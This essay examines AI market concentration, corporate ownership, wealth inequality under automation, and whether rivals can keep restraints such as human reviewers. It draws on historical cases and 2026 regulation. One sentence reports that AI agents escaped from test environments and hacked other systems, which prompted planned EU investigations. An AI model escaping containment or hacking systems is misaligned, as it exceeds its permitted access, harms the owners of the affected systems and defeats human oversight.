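On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, one firm with the whole market scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. For language-model services, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a fall from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the new level moderately concentrated, but United States agencies have counted anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023.

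Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found a lower figure for models and much higher ones for the equipment behind them:

| Market | Index | Equal firms that would give this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

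The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, so it probably makes the market look more open than it is. The supply of equipment is more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Akimitsu also notes that nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China. Those two governments therefore have authority over most of the companies a customer can choose from, even if there are a dozen.

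Imitation works against concentration, since open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by a few months. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated downloads of open models, but the share going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to more than half. People also adapt these models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

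But open models are not always cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had no clear economic advantage over its closed rivals, after accounting for its speed and how much text it generated per task. Other open models match closed ones on several valuable tasks for much less money, but running them still requires chips. If models become easy to copy and chips stay scarce, much of the profit may go to the owners of chip factories and data centres, even if millions of people have copies of the models.

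### Who controls the developers

The leading developers sell similar products but have different owners. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a business in 2019 to raise money. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. At the time of the change, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, and the non-profit held about 26% and the right to appoint the directors.

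Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began in 2021. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the company's directors. Google's AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold about half the votes through special shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation too, but it gave up that status the following year and now belongs to SpaceX, which he controls.

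China's developers are mostly private companies as well. Korinek and Vipra list Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's investors, and a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder funded DeepSeek. The Chinese government can influence these companies without owning them, because they need its approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

These legal differences don't predict which developers publish their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have public purposes in their charters and keep their best models closed, while Moonshot gives its models away. Korinek and Vipra give commercial reasons for Meta's decision to publish its Llama models. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving models away, and its first Llama model was too weak to compete in any other way.

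The clearest test of an unusual ownership structure came in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do so, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The staff won because the company couldn't work without them. If AI did most of a laboratory's research, its employees couldn't make the same threat, and whoever held the legal rights might find those rights easier to use.

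Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which fits its stated purpose. But an ordinary company might have done the same to avoid lawsuits or please the government, so we can't credit Anthropic's trust with the decision. Better evidence would be a case in which Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's non-profit overruled the managers at great cost to investors, and their decision stood.

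### If all income came from ownership

Most people own little and live mainly on wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explores what would happen if AI and robots did all the work. Today a hammer needs a worker to use it, so when rich people invest in more hammers, each extra hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. This limits how much inequality can grow, and Trammell and Patel therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that inequality from wealth had tended to grow without limit in the past. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, and Trammell and Patel expect that nearly all income would eventually go to owners.

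The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If income were distributed like wealth, it would be more unequal than in any country on record. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold much of their wealth in houses, which would earn little from automation.

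The gap could then widen, because rich people tend to save more and find better investments. Suppose one family starts with $1 million, earns 8% a year and reinvests three quarters of it. Another starts with $10,000, earns 5% and reinvests a fifth. After fifty years the first family has about $18.4 million and the second about $16,400, so the ratio of their wealth has grown from 100 to about 1,100.

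Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, which would need international agreement. Norway can tax an oilfield heavily because nobody can move it to another country, but a company can build its next robot factory wherever taxes are lower. If returns are very high, most of its factories may soon be in low-tax countries.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates their claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero from their claim that a global tax would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Neither follows from automation alone. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, model an economy in which machines eventually do every task, and find that owners receive all the income only if a further condition holds. They also favour a tax-funded basic income as a remedy, which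 would support people without giving them capital.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who debate the economics of AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One assumption that matters here is that legal owners would still control their property if AI systems ran every company. Davidson expects that they would, but Kulveit doubts it.

### Ways to spread ownership

Governments could spread ownership without waiting for a worldwide tax. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. They would also make it easier for small savers to pool their money and buy into fast-growing private companies. Most people can't buy shares in private companies, which by Trammell and Patel's count held 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

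Payments at birth would have to be large to matter. A United States scheme puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that grows to about $3,400 by age eighteen, which is too little to live on.

Sam Altman proposed a much bigger scheme in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year to a national fund, which would distribute them to all adults. Because citizens would receive shares, their income would rise with the value of AI. A government could instead own the shares on everyone's behalf, as Norway does with its oil fund. Trammell and Patel point out that complete state ownership might even be efficient, because a single enormous investor could make investments that small ones can't. But everybody would then depend on whoever controlled the state.

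People can also gain some protection without owning anything. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could treat AI companies like electricity companies, which in the United States can't unreasonably charge similar customers different prices for the same service. This resembles the American approach to the telephone. Such a rule would help a small business that relied on AI, but it wouldn't provide an income to someone who had lost her job.

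### Income without a vote

A person can receive income from an asset without any say over it. Alphabet has a class of shares that carry no votes. If a government gave every citizen some of these shares, they would all benefit from Alphabet's profits, but the founders would keep the same control. Even when shares carry votes, most small savers invest through funds whose managers vote for them. Companies also count votes by share, so someone with a thousand times as many shares has a thousand times as many votes.

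Trammell and Patel find the same gap in their own proposals. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would give everyone an income without discouraging saving. But in the long run it would still let a few people own all the capital. They therefore argue that a society that cares about power as well as income has to take a larger share from larger fortunes.

Alaska, a small test case, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the next year the state's highest court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money, because legislators must approve it each year. Many residents were angry about the cut, and they could punish politicians for it because they had votes in state elections, which they would have had without the fund.

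The dividend may still have given them a reason to use those votes. People who receive cheques from a fund have a direct interest in how the government manages it, and several hundred thousand of them are hard to ignore. Wide ownership can strengthen democracy in this way but is a poor substitute for it.

Trammell and Patel argue that people without jobs could keep what they call real power. Workers have had it because production depended on them, but people can also have it because they can cause serious disruption. Trammell and Patel hope that societies can spread enough of this ability to give everyone a say in the laws, without letting anyone "bring the world to its knees". They don't explain how, and it is hard to think of a weapon that could worry a government with an automated army and still be safe to give to every adult.

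A legal power would be safer. For example, a national fund could hold a majority of the votes in each large AI company, and citizens could elect the fund's trustees, with one vote each. The trustees could then replace directors who acted against the citizens. But if the directors refused to leave, the courts and the police would have to enforce the decision, and by then they might depend on AI systems that the same company had built.

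## Whether competition can be governed in time

A law that gives citizens a share in AI companies, or that keeps officials in charge of benefit claims, usually has some economic cost. If countries without such a law grow faster, the country that has it may repeal it or fall behind. Rivals could avoid this by all accepting the same rule, so much of the disagreement is about whether they can do that before competition eliminates those that limit themselves.

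Some invented figures show what such a rule has to achieve. Companies A and B each decide whether to keep human reviewers for important decisions. Each cell gives A's yearly profit, then B's.

| | B keeps reviewers | B drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps reviewers | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A drops reviewers | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by dropping its reviewers, and the same is true of B. So both drop them and earn 7 each, though they would earn 10 each if both kept them. Now suppose a regulator fines any company 5 for dropping its reviewers. If a company's rival keeps its reviewers, the company earns 10 by keeping its own and 9 by dropping them. If the rival drops its reviewers, the company earns 4 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. Both companies therefore keep their reviewers.

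If the fine applies only to A, however, A keeps its reviewers, B drops them, and A earns 4, which is less than it would earn with no rule.

The regulator also has to catch offenders. If it catches a fraction *q* of them and fines each one *F*, then *q* × *F* must be more than 4, the most a company can gain by dropping its reviewers. With a fine of 5, the regulator has to catch more than 80% of offenders, and with a fine of 20, more than 20%. Agreements between countries have the same problem, and no court can collect the fine.

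### Guns in Japan

Japan is the most famous example of a society giving up a powerful technology. European-style matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, spread there after 1543, during a long period of civil war. By the 1590s about 30% of soldiers in Japanese armies carried firearms. The Tokugawa family then won the wars, and its shoguns (military rulers) governed a mostly peaceful country until 1868.

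Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries. He thought this proved that people can control technology, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979). The reviewer wasn't convinced that a long peace in a closed, feudal country could prove so much.

Japanese historians have since rejected Perrin's account, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 firearms and the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Peasants used them to hunt and to keep animals off their crops. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them the next year.

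The Japanese therefore kept their guns but rarely fired them at one another. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use weapons in disputes over land or water, and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed. Villages also decided who could have a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. When peasants rose against their lords, they generally fired guns only as signals, and the lords largely refrained from shooting at them. Enomoto reports that historians see this restraint as an informal agreement, which lords kept partly because they would have lost their legitimacy if they broke it.

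Perrin was closer to the truth about weapons development. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became a familiar part of peacetime life. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by around 1700. Flintlocks, a newer type of gun, had reached Japan by 1643 but never replaced matchlocks. Peace reduced demand, but the shogunate also restricted sales and paid some gunsmiths whether or not they made anything. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the researcher Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended the industry and that peace alone doesn't explain its decline.

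The shogunate could do this because it had changed its rivals' incentives. Lords had to make regular, expensive journeys to the capital and leave their wives and heirs there, effectively as hostages. A lord who secretly built up an army risked his family as well as a war. But the Tokugawa imposed these terms after a military victory, so the case is better evidence for what a single strong authority can do than for what equal rivals can agree on. The arrangement also worked only while every serious rival was inside Japan.

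### Foreign pressure on Japan and China

That condition ended in 1853, when American warships arrived. In the 1860s Western ships bombarded two of the strongest domains, whose leaders helped overthrow the shogunate in 1868. The lords handed their domains to the emperor in 1869, and a conscript army began to replace the warrior class in 1873. Within twenty years of the warships' arrival, Japan had replaced military arrangements that had lasted more than two centuries.

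China came under similar pressure but reacted very differently. It lost wars to Britain in 1842 and to Britain and France in 1860. It had more people, more wealth and a stronger central bureaucracy than Japan. Yet *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) reports that the Chinese government collected about 30 million taels of silver a year in 1800 and barely more in 1890. The court didn't allow railways to develop until 1889. In 1898 the emperor announced sweeping reforms, but conservatives stopped them with a coup. More serious reforms began in 1901, and the dynasty fell ten years later.

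Haym and Motin attribute the difference to each country's past. China had dominated Asia for centuries, so its leaders and officials trusted methods that had always worked, whereas Japan's leaders knew their country was weak. This is plausible, but two cases can't rule out other explanations. A huge rebellion in the 1850s and 1860s had left China's regional leaders with their own armies. Many Chinese also regarded the ruling Manchu dynasty as foreign, so it couldn't unite them by appealing to nationalism as Japan's leaders did.

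Dafoe's theory relies partly on leaders who recognize a threat early and change course. China's leaders took about forty years to do so, which suggests that competition can leave an unsuccessful arrangement in place for a long time, but China suffered further defeats in the meantime. A country that wanted to protect human control over AI might be just as slow to notice that it needed an agreement with its rivals.

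### How much rivalry speeds up adoption

*Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad, covers twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country, they calculated the yearly growth in units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of railway.

They then measured how concentrated power was among states. A state's share of world power, *s*, is the average of its shares of total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. With *n* states:

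concentration = √[(sum of all *s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The measure of concentration is 0 if every state is equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. Milner and Solstad expect lower concentration to mean stronger rivalry, because more states can challenge one another.

They estimate that a fall in concentration raises the yearly growth rate of adoption by 0.336 times the size of the fall. A typical fall of 0.04 therefore raises yearly growth by about 1.3 percentage points, from 4.26% to 5.6%. After ten years, a country would have roughly 75% more telephones or tractors per person than it started with, instead of 53% more.

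Two further results support their explanation. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. The effect also grew by about 20% when they left out televisions and cash machines, which help little against a foreign threat.

The main test uses more than 82,000 observations, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because concentration has only one value each year and many other things changed in the same years. When Milner and Solstad reduced the data to 188 yearly averages, they still found the relationship, and concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation. In the full data, their model explains only about 9%. Rivalry may speed up adoption worldwide but explain little about why a particular country adopts a particular technology in a given year.

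They found no link between concentration and when people invented these twenty technologies. If that is right, rivalry affects deployment more than invention, which would make it harder to accept a capability and still limit its use.

Sweden's railways are an example of how this can happen. For more than 25 years, parliament had refused to fund them, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to pay. One supporter compared railways to fortifications. People already knew that trains could carry troops, but the war made this use seem urgent. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue. Rivalry pushed Sweden to build railways but didn't settle who would own them. The state built the main lines, and private companies built others with state guarantees for their loans.

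### Britain's separate power stations

Britain took far longer to change its electricity supply. In 1883 Sir Coutts Lindsay installed a generator to light his London art gallery, according to Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built*. Hundreds of councils and companies later built their own local systems, which the law encouraged. An Act of 1882 let a council take over a private supplier in its area after 21 years. This discouraged enterprise, according to IET's *Selected landmarks in power*. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888.

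The historian Thomas Hughes thought this fragmentation held back London's industry while Chicago's grew rapidly, as *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains. Cities grow for many reasons, so the comparison doesn't show how much London lost. Whatever the loss, it didn't lead the suppliers to merge.

The First World War convinced the government that it needed a more connected electricity system. In 1919 Parliament let local suppliers merge voluntarily, but few did. Western Power Distribution's *World War One and the electricity network* reports only two joint authorities in the four regions the company covered. So in 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board to link the most efficient power stations. The new grid had seven areas, and National Grid says a group of engineers successfully connected them all one evening without permission.

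Historians have usually explained the grid by the money it saved. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that the government cared more about keeping the power on during air raids, strikes, sabotage and accidents. Either way, compulsion succeeded after voluntary agreement had failed. But even then, hundreds of councils and companies went on supplying local customers for about twenty years, until the government nationalised the industry in 1948. Pressure for a national grid therefore did not rule out local ownership.

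### Technologies without a substitute

Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, because they rule out restraint only for technologies, such as nuclear weapons, that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute.

Several countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

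Barnett and colleagues might answer that Japan and West Germany didn't need their own bombs because the United States protected them. Governments created that substitute by forming an alliance, so whether a substitute exists can be a matter of choice. An AI treaty might offer something similar, such as guaranteed help for countries that keep people in charge of their armed forces against countries that don't.

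The superpowers also worked together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Milner and Solstad suggest that a few dominant states can do this more easily than many equal ones. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China.

But nuclear weapons are easier to restrain than AI in two ways. Making them requires rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas anyone can copy a published model. Nuclear weapons can also deter an enemy without being fired, so a country loses little by not using them, but a bank loses savings every day it leaves an AI system unused.

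The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no inspections, so nobody could check whether countries complied. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In the invented example, this is like a fine with almost no chance of detection.

The American attempt to restrict encryption collapsed within five years, according to Barnett and colleagues, but governments have still regulated how people use it. British police can, with legal permission, order a suspect to hand over a key, and refusing is a crime. A government can enforce such a law only on people within its reach, so it could regulate how its own benefits offices use AI, but not how a foreign army does.

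Human cloning is harder to interpret. Companies clone pets, yet there is no credible report of anyone cloning a person. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, so rules about human reproduction can be enforced. Barnett and colleagues may be right to discount cloning because any advantage from it is decades away, but their rule cannot be refuted if every lasting restraint counts as proof that the advantage was too slow. They would need to say in advance which uses of AI offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. Replacing programmers may qualify. Replacing judges or members of parliament is less likely to, so a country might keep people in those jobs even if Barnett and colleagues are right.

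Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned. He thinks restraint is more common than it seems, because people easily forget technologies that nobody built. But a long list of abandoned projects proves little by itself, since a government that cancels an aircraft too expensive to fly has given up almost nothing. The cases that matter for AI are those in which a country gave up something its rivals would have wanted.

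### The rules of 2026

By December 2026 companies and governments had tried several kinds of restraint on AI. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The delay reduced what attackers could gain, because a software flaw is much less useful to them once someone has repaired it. But it did not bind other developers or give them a new reason to wait.

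The United States government went further. In June an executive order called for a voluntary system in which developers would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

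So a government can take a leading model off the market very quickly, but an order against one company gives its rivals a chance to win its customers. If every American developer faces the same conditions, that advantage disappears within the United States, though Chinese developers may still benefit. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the system, according to The Information, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it treated companies alike.

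The European Union's rules come closer to the fine that applies to both companies. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so they change the payoff for rivals in that market.

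The powers don't cover what the same companies sell elsewhere, and a large enough profit could still outweigh a 3% fine. They also concern models, so they don't by themselves require a ministry to keep its officials. An early test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research protects such tests.

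China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A Chinese law would bind the companies that American rules can't easily reach. But it changes nobody's incentives until it exists, and even then each government would need a way to check that the other was enforcing its rules.

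On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to an agreement between rivals. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words or word fragments.

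Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects a limit based on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model could then become much better at running a business without getting better at predicting text.

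Navies had the same problem after 1922, when five powers agreed to limit their battleships. Several then competed by building large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty still restrained battleships until it expired at the end of 1936, partly because a battleship is hard to hide. OpenAI's proposal, which so far binds nobody, would change the incentives only if the other leading developers joined, measured the right thing, and could check one another.

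American competition law may make such agreements harder. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

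The lawsuit makes it harder for all four companies to cooperate. The law behind it makes sense, because companies that agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices high. A legislature can avoid this problem by setting the limit itself, since the companies would then not need a private agreement.

But legislatures are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained these powers more than five years later. Suppose restrained economies began with half of the world economy. If unrestrained economies grew 30% a year faster, as in the more extreme invented case earlier, the restrained share would fall to about a fifth in five years. If they grew 2% a year faster, it would still be about 48%.

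### How to tell whether the rules are holding

If two rivals each held back a model they could profitably sell, for longer than the few months others usually take to catch up, that would be good evidence that the rules were effective. It would be even stronger evidence if inspectors caught one developer breaking a limit, the developer was penalized, and the others stayed in the agreement, because the rule would then have changed the incentive to cheat.

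For deployment, researchers could compare companies that are required to keep human reviewers with competitors that aren't. The requirement would be withstanding competition if the first group kept most of its customers for several years after AI could do the work alone. To check that the reviewers had real authority, researchers could insert errors into a sample of cases and count how often the reviewers corrected them.

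Some failures would be easy to see. Governments might add an exemption every time a foreign rival released a better model, or companies might pay fines year after year because breaking the rule earned them more than the fines cost. Others would be harder to spot. A benefits office could keep every reviewer the law required but give each one thirty seconds per case. A developer could stay below an agreed limit on one test while its models improved quickly at everything the test left out.

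A rule can also look successful because nobody has much reason to break it yet. Companies that keep their reviewers in 2026 may do so because the reviewers still catch expensive mistakes.
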